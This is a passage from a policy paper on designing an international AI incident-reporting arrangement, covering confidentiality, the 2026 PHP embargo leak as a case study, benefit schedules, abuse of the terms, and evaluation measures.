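The desk should be free to send an anonymous warning immediately, but should name the reporting country only if that country consents, 30 days have passed, or someone needs the name to prevent deaths. An anonymous warning can still identify the country to anyone who knows the region if, for example, it concerns a payment system that only that country uses.

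Developers and frontier states should also promise not to suspend, reduce or reprice a country's access because of a report. They could still close the attackers' accounts. If they restricted the whole country within 90 days of a report, they would have to show an independent panel that they relied on other evidence. Governments would have to sign too, because a company's promise alone would offer little protection if its government could order it to cut off foreign customers, as the US government did to Anthropic in June 2026.

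The same rule should apply to trade and investment. Members could not cite a report as grounds for restrictions, but they could act on evidence they had found themselves. Without that exception, a negligent government could report its own failures just to gain immunity. The rule would not bind private investors or tourists, who could still stay away.

Finally, a third party should hold as much of the reward as possible. Donors could deposit a year's funding with a regional development bank, which would pay when the desk certified a claim. The bank could buy computing time from suppliers in two or more countries, so that one country's export order would not end the benefit. It could not hold access to a particular hosted model this way, because only the developer can provide that access.

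### How a leaked warning can help attackers

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In August 2026, researchers using AI tools found that attackers could exploit flaws in it to run their own code on many servers without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault on 11 August. The PHP team told large web hosts and software distributors in confidence so they could prepare for a joint release on 22 October.

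News of the flaws leaked two days early, on 20 October, when their reference numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, lists several breaches of secrecy that day, including an anonymous forum post, a leaked screenshot of an attack tool and a security firm's public confirmation. Calif had also published a demonstration video by mistake. Copies spread after it deleted the video, and the PHP Foundation believes the copies sped up work on attacks, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

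The next morning the software company Chainguard released the fix before everyone else. Attackers could now study the fix to find the flaw, while other PHP users were still waiting for the update. The PHP team brought its own release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

Attacks began before the leak and continued between the leak and the official fix. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, puts the first attempts on 17 October, so someone had either found the flaws independently or obtained the details before the leak. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) records the first suspicious request to the firm's decoy servers at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about seven hours after the leak began and 16 hours before the official fix.

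The damage from the leak is also uncertain. The PHP Foundation found no working attack among the examples it monitored on the evening of 20 October. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded that the secrecy had largely held and that the expected wave of mass break-ins had not come, partly because the flaws were hard to exploit. Attackers did compromise 24 firewalls in a campaign with targets in four countries (Corvin, 2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*), but there is no evidence that they needed the leak.

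An AI warning would carry the same risk, because it would describe a method that works and victims who have not yet protected themselves. The PHP case suggests several specific terms:

- **Put the handling rules in the message.** A forum user who helped break the secrecy later claimed not to have known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.
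- **Keep attack details separate.** The first notice should contain no working code or demonstration. Only the people building a defence should receive those.
- **Prepare a public notice in advance.** Daubois found that the most repeated advice after the leak addressed only one of the two flaws, and that none of the write-ups mentioned the official notice's first temporary remedy for the other. An accurate notice, ready to publish within an hour, would leave less room for bad advice.
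- **Name the person who can end the secrecy.** Chainguard's chief executive defended the early release by pointing to reports that attacks had begun. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, rejects that defence. Under clearer terms, a company with such evidence would take it to the desk's duty officer, who would decide for everyone.

That officer should not need unanimous agreement. PHP's developers saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but their security team worked by consensus and could not choose among several imperfect fixes, so work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this a structural failure, and the team has begun moving to majority decisions.

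### A three-part schedule of benefits

Members should receive some benefits before an incident, some when they report one, and some after outsiders have checked what happened. The amounts below are illustrative.

| Part | When it arrives | What the country receives | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing benefits | Every year | About $2 million in computing time, training and detection tools, plus alerts from developers | A contact point that answers at all hours, and a yearly exercise |
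| Containment help | Within 24 hours of a credible first report | Up to 300 expert days, and action by developers and cloud companies | A named official, one piece of evidence that others can check, and a reason to suspect AI |
| Recovery support | Half within 30 days of verification, the rest after an audit | Half of repair costs and documented losses, including losses caused by reporting, up to $10 million | Evidence of the incident and its costs |

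A reporting state should get help with containment before the incident is proven, because the evidence may disappear in the meantime. Recovery support can come after proof, since it repays a loss that has already happened.

Combining the three parts allows each to be smaller. In the earlier hospital example with weak help and a 30% chance of exposure, future access had to be worth about $43 million to make reporting the better choice. If the government also expects $10 million in recovery support, its net cost of reporting falls from $25 million to $15 million. Silence already carries an expected penalty of $12 million, and a 30% chance of losing $10 million in standing benefits, about five years of the standing package, adds the remaining $3 million.

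The schedule works much less well for private copies. If the chance of exposure is only 5%, standing benefits would have to be worth $260 million.

For 20 members, standing benefits would cost $40 million a year. Ten serious incidents might add about $5 million in expert time and perhaps $20 million in recovery support, although recovery support would cost $100 million if every incident reached the ceiling. The bank would need a reserve or an insurer.

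### How members and donors could abuse the terms

| Failure | How it would show | Term that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated reports | Claims far above what bank records or repair invoices support | Verification before recovery support, and no payment for a falsified claim |
| A flood of trivial reports | A growing queue and slower replies to urgent notices | No payment per report, and one monthly list for minor cases |
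| Neglect of detection | No reports from a country where developers and victims see incidents | Yearly tests with planted incidents, and benefits in the form of detection tools |
| Lax controls | Repeated incidents with the same cause | A smaller share of recovery support for each repeat |
| Concealment by officials | Victims or journalists contact the desk before the government does | A direct channel, protection for staff and payment to the organisation that reported |
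| Donors who do not deliver | Empty accounts, late responders or refused requests | Advance deposits, and suspension of the reporting duty when benefits stop |

A government that lost $4 million and can claim half of its losses would receive $2 million for an honest report. If it reports a loss of $8 million and nobody notices, it receives $4 million. If a government caught exaggerating receives nothing, such a claim pays only when auditors catch fewer than half of them. Auditors should be able to catch more than half when the claims rest on invoices and bank losses, but estimates of lost investment are much easier to inflate, so the terms could set a fixed, modest payment for lost investment.

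Even honest reports can overwhelm a small team. PHP's security team published 15 flaws between 1 July and mid-October 2026, and worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that someone on the team reads each report and tries to reproduce it before the team gives a verdict. AI tools help group similar reports, but people make each decision.

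If 20 members each send one report a day and the incident desk can examine only ten a day, 50 reports will be waiting after five days. The duty officer should therefore sort reports first by whether the harm is continuing, and merge those that share a cause. Fining members for weak reports would clear the queue faster, but it would discourage the uncertain early reports that the arrangement exists to collect.

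Neglect is harder to prove, because a country with no reports may have had no incidents. The desk could plant ten harmless simulated incidents a year in systems whose owners had agreed, and count how many the national team found. The difference between finding three one year and five the next could be luck, so a low count should lead to more training before any loss of benefits. Providing detection tools instead of cash also helps, since a finance ministry cannot easily divert log-storage software to other uses.

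A country that expects a rescue may take fewer precautions. Making it pay half its own losses reduces that temptation. Recovery support could fall from 50% to 25% of losses if the same unrepaired flaw causes a second incident, provided the country had received the money and time to fix it. Containment help should never be reduced, because the next victims may be in other countries.

Officials may still hide an incident to protect their jobs. The terms should therefore pay part of the recovery support directly to the hospital or bank that reported the incident, and forbid it from firing staff who contacted the desk. Enforcement would depend on national courts, which may be weak. A government that hides an incident should lose its standing benefits for a year, but keep most of them if it discloses the incident before anyone else exposes it.

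Donors should also face penalties. If less than 80% of the promised standing benefits had arrived after 90 days, the reporting duty would be suspended until they arrived. The desk would also publish how quickly each donor had responded to requests. A donor could still choose to accept a bad reputation rather than pay, so the advance deposit matters most.

### Whose harms count

Suppose Kenya's health ministry needs computing power to test medical translation software. A badly designed arrangement would provide it only if Kenya assigned scarce engineers to watch for stolen model weights and AI help with biological weapons, dangers that richer states had chosen. A translation tool that endangered Kenyan patients would trigger no report and no help, even if it was already harming them.

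Delegates raised the underlying complaint at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. The opinion article *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) recounts that Pakistan's delegate criticised a small group of countries and companies for writing the safety standards. A South African speaker demanded frameworks that fit conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister pointed out that when AI infrastructure is concentrated in a few places, so is the evidence about its risks.

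Orembo, a member of the technical committee working on Kenya's AI policy, distinguishes between risks that come from a model's capabilities and risks that appear when an institution uses it. A credit-scoring system may quietly exclude informal workers, or an automated welfare system may leave people with no way to appeal. The UN's scientific panel on AI highlighted machine translations that had rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A model that passes every test at a leading AI institute can still cause these harms.

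Reporting conditions could make the imbalance worse. If the terms leave out a harm, nobody reports it, so it looks rare when governments revise the list. Poorer countries could refuse to join, but they have few other suppliers. Wiaterek and Snoeij warn that sharing benefits can create dependence, and that countries which supplied genetic resources for health research usually did not receive the promised benefits. The duty to report would also be one-sided if frontier states received warnings without having to send any.

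Attacks on hospitals and payment systems hurt poor countries too, as people often reply, and Orembo accepts that the dangers of frontier models deserve attention. But this shared risk does not explain why other governments should decide which harms count.

To address more of the objection, the terms could let each member list a few harms of its own, as the fourth trigger allows, and receive the same help for them. For example, if complaints to a regulator about a lending app rose from the usual 40 a month to 90, the developer would have to investigate. Slow harms can fall short of every severity threshold, so a national authority should be able to decide that a rise in complaints is serious enough to qualify.

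Donors could also keep basic programmes unconditional. Frontier states could accept a duty to warn members within 24 hours of learning about misuse that threatens them. Recipient countries could hold half the votes on triggers and spending. Standing benefits could help pay for the regional safety institute that Orembo proposes under the African Union.

These terms address the complaint about uncounted harms fairly well. They do less to reduce dependence, because the same few countries would still supply the chips and models. If donors refuse to fund local triggers, they are buying a warning service for themselves, and poorer countries should charge them for it as such.

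### One attack under two sets of terms

Imagine a country of ten million people whose banks share an instant payment system. Criminals fine-tune an open-weight Chinese model to impersonate customers and persuade bank help desks to reset their passwords. They steal $50,000 on the first day, and the amount doubles each day until someone stops them. The figures are invented.

Unlike the good terms set out above, bad terms require proof that AI caused the harm, offer no confidentiality, and provide help only after verification.

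| Day | Good terms | Bad terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A bank notices replies that arrive within seconds in three local languages. It saves the chats and calls the national cyber team. | The bank notices the same thing but fears a fine. It saves nothing and tells nobody. |
| 2 | Losses reach $150,000 and a bank in a neighbouring country reports similar thefts. The cyber team sends a first notice with the model marked "unknown". Remote responders start work that evening. | The cyber team hears rumours. Government lawyers decide that nobody has proved AI was involved, so the country need not report. |
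| 3 | Responders trace some messages to rented machines abroad. The cloud company copies and stops them. The desk warns other banks without naming the country or the model. | Officials suspect a Chinese model and argue over whether telling Washington would endanger a Chinese loan. |
| 4 | The criminals move to another cloud company. The maker of the payment software issues a rule that delays transfers after a password reset, and every bank installs it by midnight. The thefts stop at $750,000. | The criminals wipe their first machines and rent new ones. |
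| 5 | A bank employee posts the warning online. The desk publishes its prepared notice within an hour. | The ministry finally asks for help. It emails a detailed description of the attack to 40 foreign officials. |
| 6 | The second cloud company uses the model's fingerprint to find and stop another copy. | The email leaks and a second gang copies the method. |
| 7 | Engineers check the banks for stolen passwords. | A foreign card company suspends its service in the country. |
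| 8 | Payments are running normally, and auditors start checking the losses. | The central bank shuts the payment system for a day. The thefts stop at $12.75 million. |
| 30 | The government files its full account. The fund accepts $1.25 million in thefts and repairs and approves $625,000. | The donor asks for forensic evidence that no longer exists, and pays nothing. |

Speed accounts for most of the difference. Under the good terms, the country avoids $12 million in thefts and receives only $625,000 in recovery support. If the same response had started two days later, the criminals would have taken $3.15 million.

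The good version also assumes that bank staff notice the pattern on the first day and that the software maker can write a safe rule by the fourth. If those assumptions fail, better terms would help much less. Real thefts would probably not double for eight days, since banks limit transfers and criminals run out of accounts to receive the money. A slower attack would narrow the gap between the two versions.

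### Judging an arrangement after two years

The number of reports is a poor measure by itself because it could rise if governments become more honest, detect more incidents, or face more attacks. Evaluators should instead collect several figures to detect different failures.

| Measure | Encouraging result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a victim's first complaint to the first notice | A falling median, with few very long delays | Fast notices only after press coverage |
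| Who reported first | Members sent the first notice for most serious incidents | Journalists or foreign companies usually did |
| Time from notice to useful help | Under 24 hours in most urgent cases | Responders arrive after the evidence has gone |
| Benefits delivered | At least 90% of what donors promised | The reporting duty keeps lapsing |
| Penalties after reports | Few, and the fund covered part of the loss | Members lose access or trade and stop reporting |
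| Harms on national lists | Developers investigate and fix them | Reports arrive but receive no help |
| Share of alarms that prove true | Somewhere in the middle | Nearly all, which suggests that governments wait for certainty, or almost none |

Evaluators can also roughly estimate how many incidents everyone missed. Suppose members report 30 incidents, developers independently find 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The members found 12 of the developers' 20, or 60%. If they found the same share of all incidents, the total would be 50, and 12 incidents would be on neither list. The estimate would be too low if both sides tend to notice the same obvious cases, and it would leave out most incidents involving private copies.

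Sponsors could test whether the benefits changed behaviour by admitting countries in two groups, a year apart, and choosing the order at random. During that year, the second group would show what happened without the arrangement, a comparison the meningitis study lacked. Both groups would need to start keeping records before the first one joined.

Twenty countries are still too few for firm conclusions. If six of the ten early members reported a serious incident promptly and three of the ten later ones did, chance could easily explain the difference. Evaluators should also read the individual cases and ask the officials involved, in confidence, what nearly stopped them from reporting. If most say that help came too slowly, the sponsors should move money from computing time to responders, but more responders will not change much if the main worry was losing trade or a job.
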